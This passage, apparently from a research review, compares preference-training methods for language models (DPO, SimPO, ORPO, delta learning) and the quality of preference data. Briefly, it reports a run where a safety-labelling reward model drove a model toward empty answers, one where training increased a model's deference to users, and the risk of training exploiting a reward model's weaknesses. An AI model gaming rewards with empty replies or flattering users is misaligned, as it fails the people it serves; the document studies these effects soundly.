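where o_i is one of the model's answers, y is the chosen answer, A is an advantage and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The three terms are meant to provide exploration, imitation and a comparison between the two. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, so most of the third term's effect on y cancels. With beta at 0.5 and lambda at 0.6, the whole expression amounts to a weight of 1.6 on the model's own answers and between 0.5 and 0.6 on the chosen one. If the model's answers are mostly better than the chosen answer, A_y becomes negative and training pushes the chosen answer's probability down. This is useful with HH-RLHF, where many chosen answers are poor.

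On the helpfulness prompts, DeepSeek-V3 rated the GRAO-trained Qwen2.5-7B's answers above the chosen answers 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.9% for GRPO, 57.8% for DPO and 31.0% for SFT. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the training rewards, which favours GRAO and GRPO over DPO and SFT. GRAO's 3.7-point lead over GRPO is more convincing because both methods had this advantage. Wang and colleagues did not test SFT followed by GRPO, the baseline that overturned the earlier results in mathematics.

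## What makes preference data good

Most of the experiments so far compared training methods on the same data. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, better preference data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO. But a dataset can be good in one way and poor in another.

| Part of data quality | How researchers measure it | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Share of pairs in which a second judge also prefers the chosen answer | The second judge makes mistakes too |
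| Good chosen answers | Average score from a reward model or a language model | Scores can reward style or length |
| Gap between chosen and rejected | Difference between the two scores | Changes whenever either answer changes |
| Prompt difficulty | A language model's rating, from very easy to very hard | What is hard depends on the model in training |
| Coverage and diversity | Shares of different task types; number of models that wrote the answers | Task types are broad |
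| Closeness to the model's own answers | Share of on-policy answers | The model's own answers may be poor |
| Size | Number of pairs | Near-duplicates count as new pairs |

A single change often affects several of these properties. Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, and removing doubtful labels shrinks the dataset and can change its mix of tasks.

### How reliable the labels are

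*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets: TuluDPO (the data behind the Tülu 3 models), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a code dataset, and a mixture named after ORPO. A separate reward model scored both answers in every pair. In four of the datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher for the code dataset, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

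This doesn't mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model makes errors too, and even InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with one another. Many pairs, especially in HelpSteer, also contain two answers of nearly equal quality.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how much such disagreements matter. They had two models answer each prompt and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it reversed about one label in five. The average score on 11 tests was 63.4 with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7).

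In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to 3,500 math problems, using every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. The model scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped slightly. Some of the gain therefore probably did not depend on whether the final answers were right.

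Systematic errors in preference labels are more dangerous than scattered ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a reward model labelled a small model's answers for safety throughout training. Within 500 steps, the answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, while the win rate measured by the same reward model rose above 70%. The labels kept rewarding empty answers because they are harmless.

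### Changing one side of the pair

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the answers as best, high, medium, low and worst. Some runs kept the best answer as chosen and varied the rejected one, while others kept the worst answer as rejected and varied the chosen one. All runs used DPO with beta at 0.1.

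| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | IFEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
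| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected answer from high to worst raised it by only 2.9 points, even though its reward score changed more (5.3 points against 4.0). On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, the corresponding gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

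The chosen and rejected answers mattered about equally on tests that a program can grade. GSM8K scores varied by 1.8 points in each set of runs, and IFEval scores by about 1.5. The large effect of the chosen answer therefore applies mainly to chat quality as scored by a judge model, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

Pan and colleagues also separated the quality of the chosen answers from the size of the gap. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was about the same, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical. In a further comparison, a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points. They list chosen quality as constant there, but the chosen answers' average scores differed by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so part of that gain came from better answers.

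If most of the gain from preference data comes from the chosen answers, SFT on those answers should achieve most of it. It did on the chat test, with a win rate of 35.8% compared with 36.5% for DPO on the best and worst answers. DPO still did better on TruthfulQA (62.2% against 57.1%) and IFEval (77.4% against 74.1%). The chat result may help explain ORPO's good chat scores on UltraFeedback, since at its usual lambda ORPO is mostly SFT on the chosen answers.

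There is a mathematical reason for the similarity when the rejected answers come from the model in training. To a first approximation, for a small beta, the DPO gradient is then

∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇( L_SFT + (β/2) · KL )

where KL is the divergence from the reference model. The rejected answers drop out of the main term because pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect. Pan and colleagues tried this version of DPO too, and it scored 37.6%.

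### The model that DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues derived a formula for the model with the lowest possible DPO loss:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here π_w(y | x) is how often the answer y appears among the chosen answers to prompt x, and π_l(y | x) is how often it appears among the rejected ones. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently of each other.

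Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a better one and a worse one. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The better answer makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones.

- The better answer beats the worse one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs.
- The worse answer beats the better one in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs.
- The other 48% compare an answer with itself and teach the model nothing.

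The better answer therefore wins 36 of every 52 informative pairs, which gives it odds of 2.25 to 1. DPO's loss is lowest when its margin equals log 2.25, or 0.81. Because the margin is β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers, the log-odds must change by 0.81/β.

| Beta | Change in log-odds | Probability of the better answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
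| 0.1 | 8.11 | 0.9997 |

In every case, the model gives the better answer more often than it appears in the chosen data. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to do much better than its chosen answers. They point out that with beta at 1 and rejected answers from the reference model, the formula gives exactly the distribution of the chosen answers. But with beta at 0.1, the value in their experiments, the same set-up raises the better answer's probability to 0.98, not 0.60.

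The formula also treats the two sides of the pair symmetrically. Raising the better answer's share among the chosen answers from 60% to 80% has the same effect as lowering its share among the rejected answers from 40% to 20%, so the formula alone doesn't explain why chosen answers mattered more on the chat test. The team's explanation is that many changes to the rejected answers involve text that almost never appears among the chosen ones, so replacing a bad answer with a terrible one makes little difference to what the model should write.

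Real training stops well short of this ideal. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so the chosen answer appears once as chosen and never as rejected, which makes its ratio infinite. A low learning rate and a limited number of passes over the data keep the model from fitting that ratio.

### Answers that are missing from the data

In a second theorem, on coverage, Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the preference data. They conclude that DPO can promote the best answers only if the dataset contains examples of them.

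The proof treats each answer as having its own parameter, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves nearly the same theorem and then shows where it fails. After one training step on a single pair, the probability of an unrelated answer barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable. After one step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen answers became less probable, which the theorem doesn't predict either.

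Geng and colleagues found a much larger exception. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. DPO reduced it to 1.1 when the preference was reversed and left it at about 6 when both answers had three headings. DPO had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond anything in the data.

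### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Geng and colleagues then tried to use this effect to improve a model's general abilities. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

They started from the same Tülu 3 8B SFT model as Pan and colleagues. The standard Tülu 3 preference data has answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. They kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Generating these answers took about 6% of the original computation.

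| Model | Average of 11 tests | IFEval | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected answers) | 45.8 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen answers) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT (starting model) | 57.2 | 71.3 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on the standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 80.4 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

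The weak pairs worked as well as the standard data, but the models that produced them were weaker than the starting model only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored twice as high as the starting model on MATH, so the starting model could have learned mathematics from a stronger model's responses. IFEval gives clearer evidence, because both Qwen models scored lower than the starting model, which still gained 7.3 points after training.

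Other experiments also support the hypothesis, and in these it is clearer which model is stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3. Starting from the same 63.9, training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the reversed run suggests that it came from the labels. On a version of UltraFeedback without answers from stronger models, DPO raised the same model's average to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

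Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. The pull towards the better teacher and the push away from the worse one partly cancel, leaving the direction in which the better teacher is more accurate. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · noise

where α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The noise is the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's own. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. The left side is then 0.096. If the teachers' errors are random and the model has 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.013, so the student nearly always improves. But language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many errors, which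 would make the noise larger.

The team also made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. The trained model's scores rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but improving them further made little difference. Two datasets made the model worse. Both used chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, with rejected answers from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. These chosen and rejected answers were all much better than what the starting model could write, and training lowered the probability of both.

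Lee and colleagues found that delta learning also works for reasoning. Pairs from two weak reasoning models improved Nemotron-8B about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using stronger models to generate the chosen answers hardly changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved the results on science and code. Since the rejected answers always came from the same weak model, this improvement could be due to better chosen answers or a wider gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers.

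### How far the two findings agree

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, while Geng and colleagues conclude that a gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers can be enough to improve the model. Pan's formula supports the second conclusion. Suppose the reference model already gives the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that answer makes up 60% of the chosen data and 40% of the rejected data, as before. With beta at 1, the formula gives a new probability of 90%, whereas SFT on the chosen answers would pull it down towards 60%. If the better answer is equally common in the chosen and rejected data, the probability stays at 80%, and if the labels are reversed, it falls to 64%. The control runs in the delta learning experiments followed the same pattern.

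A large beta should leave the model little room to surpass its data, but the values of 5 and 10 that Geng and colleagues used are smaller than they look, because the Tülu 3 recipe they followed averages log-probabilities over tokens. For a 300-token answer, a beta of 5 in that loss corresponds to about 0.017 in the ordinary one, which is lower than the 0.1 in Pan's experiments.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the studies' different tests. Pan's large effect appeared on AlpacaEval 2, while most of the 11 tests in the delta learning study have answers that can be checked. The range of answer quality may explain more of it. If Pan's low-ranked answers were worse than the starting model's own, both teams would expect improving the chosen answers to help. The two studies scored answers on different scales, so the published scores aren't enough to tell whether this explains the disagreement.

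The formula predicts an improvement whenever the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones, so it doesn't explain why pairs from very strong models did harm. The harm probably occurred because the two answers share parameters and training them apart can damage both, which the formula leaves out.

Preference data seems to work better when it includes some of the model's own answers, especially if the chosen answers are good. When Pan and colleagues rebuilt 10% of their pairs to include an answer from the model, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with the best chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with weaker ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

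### Diversity with the size held fixed

A dataset in which two models write all the answers has a weakness that more data can't fix. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider features that have nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, someone who looks only at bullet points can identify the chosen answer with an accuracy of

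1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If bullet points predict the preferred answer with 70% accuracy, DPO can lower its loss by learning to write them, and every additional pair from the same two models reinforces this. When many models write the answers, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected one, so the bias partly cancels, unless better models also tend to use more bullet points.

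To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of training steps fixed and changed which models wrote the answers. The original dataset had answers from many models, ranked by a judge model. Each new version had answers from one larger and one smaller model of the same family, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. The table shows how OLMo 2 1B's scores changed, in percentage points.

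| Source of answers | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| One pair of models (average of several pairs) | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The labelling method changed along with the number of models writing the answers, so diversity may not explain all of the gain. But when the team used several models and still labelled by size, without a judge, most of the trained models recovered part of the loss. Using a more varied set of models to write the answers therefore seems to help on its own. However, the experiment did not vary the range of tasks.

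These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of models. One possible reason is that some of Curci's pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, came from models far stronger than the 1-billion-parameter student. Geng's team had also seen harm from overly strong pairs. This doesn't obviously explain why Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B also failed.

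Olmo 3 builds preference pairs in two ways. For the Think model, it pairs chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. For the Instruct model, it adds pairs drawn from a varied pool of models and labeled by a judge, and the two kinds of data gave complementary gains. The Qwen pairs contributed more to Olmo 3's tendency to defer to users, perhaps partly because they all share a bias.

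### Task coverage and UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each of their five datasets with the same settings. All eight had their best average score across 14 tests when trained on TuluDPO. TuluDPO is also the largest of the five datasets, so its lead may reflect size as much as quality.

They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. A language model rated each prompt for clarity and difficulty and assigned it to one of 12 task types. The first version kept only pairs that met these conditions:

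1. The prompt was good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
2. The reward model preferred the chosen answer.
3. The chosen answer's reward was above the lowest quarter for its dataset, or in the top fifth for the code dataset.

After removing duplicates, the team had 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information.

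| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| TuluDPO | About 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more reasoning and information | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave all eight models higher average scores. On Llama, the quality filters alone only matched TuluDPO. The filters also changed the mix of tasks, cutting the share of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%, and the IFEval score fell by a point. Most of the improvement on Llama came after the team added pairs for specific tasks.

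This suggests that task coverage matters, but the published shares don't fit the recipe. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code should have raised their combined share from 42% to about 47%, but the reported share fell to 37%. The later versions may therefore differ from the first in ways the recipe doesn't describe. A random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same five datasets would be a fairer baseline than TuluDPO, because it would separate the benefit of the filters from the benefit of combining several sources.

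The evidence on prompts is weaker. Chosen answers to clearer prompts had higher reward scores, but this may only mean that clear prompts are easier to answer well. Most prompts in all five datasets were of medium or high difficulty, so the comparison provides little evidence about easier ones.

### How many pairs, and which ones

LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) popularized the idea that a small, carefully chosen dataset can be enough, using only 1,000 SFT examples. It argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a style. Later results fit this better for conversation than for difficult skills. Chat models got most of the benefit of UltraChat from a small part of it, whereas a small Llama model's mathematics score was still rising with hundreds of thousands of worked solutions.

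A small set of preference data can also work as well as a much larger one. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning in each solution, then selected the pairs with the largest differences in rating. Training on 5,000 of these pairs worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed logically from the one before. How much the selection helped depends on how well 5,000 random pairs would have done.

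Oh and colleagues found in April 2026 that choosing preference pairs at random can be a strong competitor to active selection. They used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels some of them. Active selection first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit score. Both methods used the same number of labels.

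On UltraFeedback prompts, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the model and GPT-5 as the judge, random selection gave a win rate of 54.7% against the SFT model. Active selection gave 49.0%, so it was no better than that model. Random selection also beat active selection by 4.3 and 6.5 points with two smaller versions of GPT-5 as the judge. Active selection took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds compared with 9.

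Active selection sometimes seemed to make training more stable. On safety prompts, some Gemma 2B runs with random selection collapsed and lost much of their general ability, while the active runs did not. But on UltraFeedback, some active runs also collapsed, including with a Llama model that stayed stable under random selection. With three seeds per setting, a single failed run can change the average greatly.

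Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh answers are so informative that a random sample is hard to improve on. They tested only one active selection method and no model larger than seven billion parameters. Their result isn't evidence against cleaning a fixed dataset, which removes potentially misleading pairs. Cleaned data probably helped ORPO's Mistral model. Active selection tries to pick the most useful pairs from a pool where the same judge labels everything, so it can't correct that judge's mistakes.

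## How much the preference algorithm changes the result

Most of the experiments on data used DPO throughout and changed the preference pairs. The reverse experiment keeps the pairs fixed and changes the algorithm. Researchers use the word "algorithm" for both minor and major design choices.

| Choice | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the loss | The formula that turns the answers' probabilities into a loss | SimPO instead of DPO |
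| Ranking type | Whether the loss depends on the gap within a pair or on each answer separately | ORPO's preference term (pairwise) instead of ASFT's (pointwise) |
| Source of the answers | Whether the model learns from fixed answers (offline) or from answers it has just written (online) | PPO instead of DPO on fixed pairs |

When researchers tune each loss, the best ones usually score within a few points of each other, and pairwise losses tend to beat pointwise ones. Online training can make a larger difference, but it also changes the answers the model learns from.

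### SimPO's loss and its settings

SimPO is a good example of a changed formula. Its loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( β · (s_w − s_l) − γ )

where s_w and s_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers. The new term γ is a target margin, unrelated to the weight called γ in DPO with an SFT term. The model ranks a pair by the full margin only when the gap s_w − s_l is larger than γ/β.

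β and γ therefore have to be chosen together. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 2.0 and a γ of 0.5, following Meng and colleagues' recommendations. The gap must then exceed 0.25, so a typical token in the chosen answer must be more than 1.28 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. With a β of 0.1 and the same γ, the gap must exceed 5, which is a factor of 148. Even if the model were certain of every token in the chosen answer, a typical token in the rejected answer would need a probability below 0.7%.

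A small beta also keeps the loss from flattening out. When the gap reaches 2, the loss gradient for the pair has fallen to 5% of its initial size with beta at 2.0, but only to 92% with beta at 0.1. With the smaller beta, training therefore keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones, and there is no reference model to limit this.

DPO applies beta to the sum over all tokens in an answer, while SimPO applies it to the average per token. For a 100-token answer, DPO's usual beta of 0.1 is equivalent to a beta of 10 on the average, so the same beta has very different effects in the two methods.

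### Twenty losses on the same problems

The most systematic comparison of loss formulas is Li's test of 20 losses on GSM8K, part of a study with about 240 training runs. All 20 losses used the same code, optimiser and learning rate. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Li ran each loss five times on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared the other 19 with DPO. The table shows some of the results.

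| Loss | GSM8K (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, chance alone would often produce a p-value below 0.05. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. Eleven losses had higher averages than DPO, but the only loss that differed significantly from it was SimPO, which was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

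The advice is reasonable, but the test was too weak to show that the losses are equally good. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but by the rule of thumb given earlier, five runs with DPO's standard deviation can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, even before the correction. With the correction, a loss as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant, so ORPO's 4.1-point lead may well be real even though it was not significant.

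The one-point estimate is also doubtful. It is close to the 1.2-point spread among DPO, IPO and KTO in Li's first 1.5B runs, but the spread was 3.2 points after Li fixed the data-order bug.

That bug may also have affected the comparison of 20 losses. For 12 of them, the final training loss was exactly the same under all five seeds but the GSM8K scores differed, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure.

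A high score in this test does not always mean that training went well. With a loss called SPPO, the training loss rose to 84, whereas DPO's loss starts at 0.69. Yet the SPPO models averaged 52.6% on GSM8K, almost three points above DPO.

The settings also suited some losses better than others. Li writes that every loss ran at its published defaults, but the listed configuration uses a beta of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, with SimPO's γ at 0.5. A beta of 0.1 is normal for DPO but is a twentieth of the value recommended for SimPO. SimPO may therefore have come last more because of its settings than its formula.

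All the runs also started from instruction-tuned models, and the ranking could be different for a model fresh from SFT.

### Model size and answer format

Li also tested a smaller set of methods at four model sizes. The first four columns of scores in the next table use GSM8K's strict marking, which counts an answer only if it has the required format. The last column uses a more lenient rule.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
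|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict marking, SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and first at 7B. The 7B models used LoRA and the smaller ones did not, but Li found little difference between LoRA and full training at 3B. Li therefore attributes the reversal to model size.

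However, the reversal depends on the scoring rule. Under the lenient rule, SimPO is fourth of the five methods at 7B and DPO is first. SimPO is the only method that scores clearly higher under the strict rule than the lenient one. This may be because the SimPO model kept writing after giving its answer, since the lenient rule in the test software takes the last number in a response. Li instead takes the gap as a sign of very well-formatted answers.

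The 7B ranking is also based on effectively one run per method, because Li reran only the 1.5B and 3B models after fixing the bug. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is within the variation between seeds at 3B.

Formatting also distorts the 3B results. SFT and DPO appear to improve the model slightly under strict marking. Under lenient marking, the untrained model scored 62.9%, compared with 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. All three methods may have made the model worse at arithmetic, or at least at presenting its answers clearly.

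A 19-point spread between the methods shrank to about half a point on MATH. This may be because the models trained only on GSM8K, which hardly affected their performance on harder problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained 1.5B model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one. If training barely changes the scores on a test, those scores cannot show which algorithm is better. The margin of error on MATH is also more than half a point for each model, so the order of the methods there means little.

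### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference losses after SFT and tuned each much more carefully, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates. With this tuning, SimPO was no longer the weakest method on small models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it won 91.6% of summary comparisons, against 91.2% for DPO, and the eight methods had similar length-controlled win rates in chat. The models and tasks differed from Li's, but small size alone doesn't make SimPO fail.

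The clearest differences appeared between pairwise and pointwise losses. The table gives Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback.

| Pairwise loss | Score (%) | Pointwise loss | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO's preference term | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT's preference term | 13.5 |

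The pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise ones 15.3%. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, and the same was true for Mistral 7B on both tests. There was no consistent difference between losses that scored answers against a reference model and those that scored them by their odds.

Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise losses produced the largest gap on every measure for the 8B model, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Lucky settings don't explain the gap, because every pairwise loss still had a higher length-controlled win rate than every pointwise one when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best settings for each method.

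Their explanation involves what they call prompt-level bias, the average score a model gives all possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer at +3 and the rejected one at +1. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 2, so it is low, at 0.13, and pushes each answer with a strength of 0.12. A pointwise loss like ASFT's is low only when the rejected answer scores below zero, so here it is 1.36 and pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of 0.73.

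Lowering both scores by 2 would cut the pointwise loss to 0.63 but leave the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity on shifts like this, which leaves less for pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

They expect the difference to show mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks, a model has enough capacity for both jobs, and on hard tasks a small model can't do either well. This fits the 3B results, where nearly every method won more than 90% of the summary comparisons and the chat results showed no clear difference between methods.

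The tests could produce the same pattern without any limit on capacity. When nearly all methods win more than 90% of comparisons, the best can't score much higher than most of the others. When a 3B model wins only about 11% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, real differences in quality may hardly affect the score. Gorbatovski and colleagues' toy experiments support their explanation but don't rule out this alternative.

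Cal-DPO's loss contains the whole DPO formula for a beta of 1, plus two squared terms that pull the chosen and rejected answers' scores towards fixed targets. Although it compares the two answers, it performed like the pointwise losses. So the problem may be fixing the level of each score rather than failing to compare the answers.

The effect is large enough to matter when choosing a loss, and it helps explain why ORPO's preference term did better than ASFT's after a separate SFT stage.

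### Using one judge for training and testing

In most comparisons, one source labels the preference pairs and a different judge scores the final model, so an algorithm can learn the labels well and still score poorly. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using one reward model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the pairs and to score the results.

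The experiments began with SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. Each model answered 120,000 prompts several times. For each prompt, the answer with the highest reward became the chosen one, and a random answer became the rejected one.

The team also proposed a general loss called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). DPO uses only the information that one answer is better, whereas RPO also uses how much better it is:

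L_RPO = D( r_π(y₁) − r_π(y₂), η · (r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)) )

Here r_π is DPO's implicit score, r* is the judge's reward, η scales the rewards, and D measures how far apart the two gaps are. If D is a KL divergence and the target gap is infinite, the result is ordinary DPO. If D is a squared distance and the target gap is a constant, the result is IPO. Many losses with different names are therefore the same formula with different choices for D and the target.

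The table shows each model's win rate (%) against its SFT starting point on held-out prompts. Fixed-data runs used two answers per prompt unless otherwise noted.

| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RPO with KL divergence | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO with squared distance | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO with KL, four fixed answers | 70.2 | 77.1 |
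| RPO with KL, four new answers (online) | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| The same, with a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

DPO, SimPO and RPO with KL divergence scored within three points of one another at both sizes. RPO also uses how much better the chosen answer was, but this did not give it an advantage over DPO. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made little difference either.

KTO and the squared version of RPO did clearly worse, so the form of the loss can matter. KTO doesn't use the gap between the two answers in a pair, so its result is consistent with pairwise losses having an advantage. But the squared version of RPO does compare answers and still did worse, while IPO, another squared loss, did well in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests. Whether a loss is pairwise therefore isn't enough to predict how well it will work.

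This set-up is good at showing how highly a given reward model scores each algorithm's answers, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer those answers. If an algorithm learned to exploit a weakness in the reward model, its answers would still score well because the same reward model grades them. The 70B results also come from one run per method.

### Fixed answers and new answers

Moving from fixed to new answers raised the win rate of RPO with KL divergence by more than eight points at both sizes, which is more than switching among the three best losses did. But this gain depended on the online runs having access to the true judge to score every new answer.

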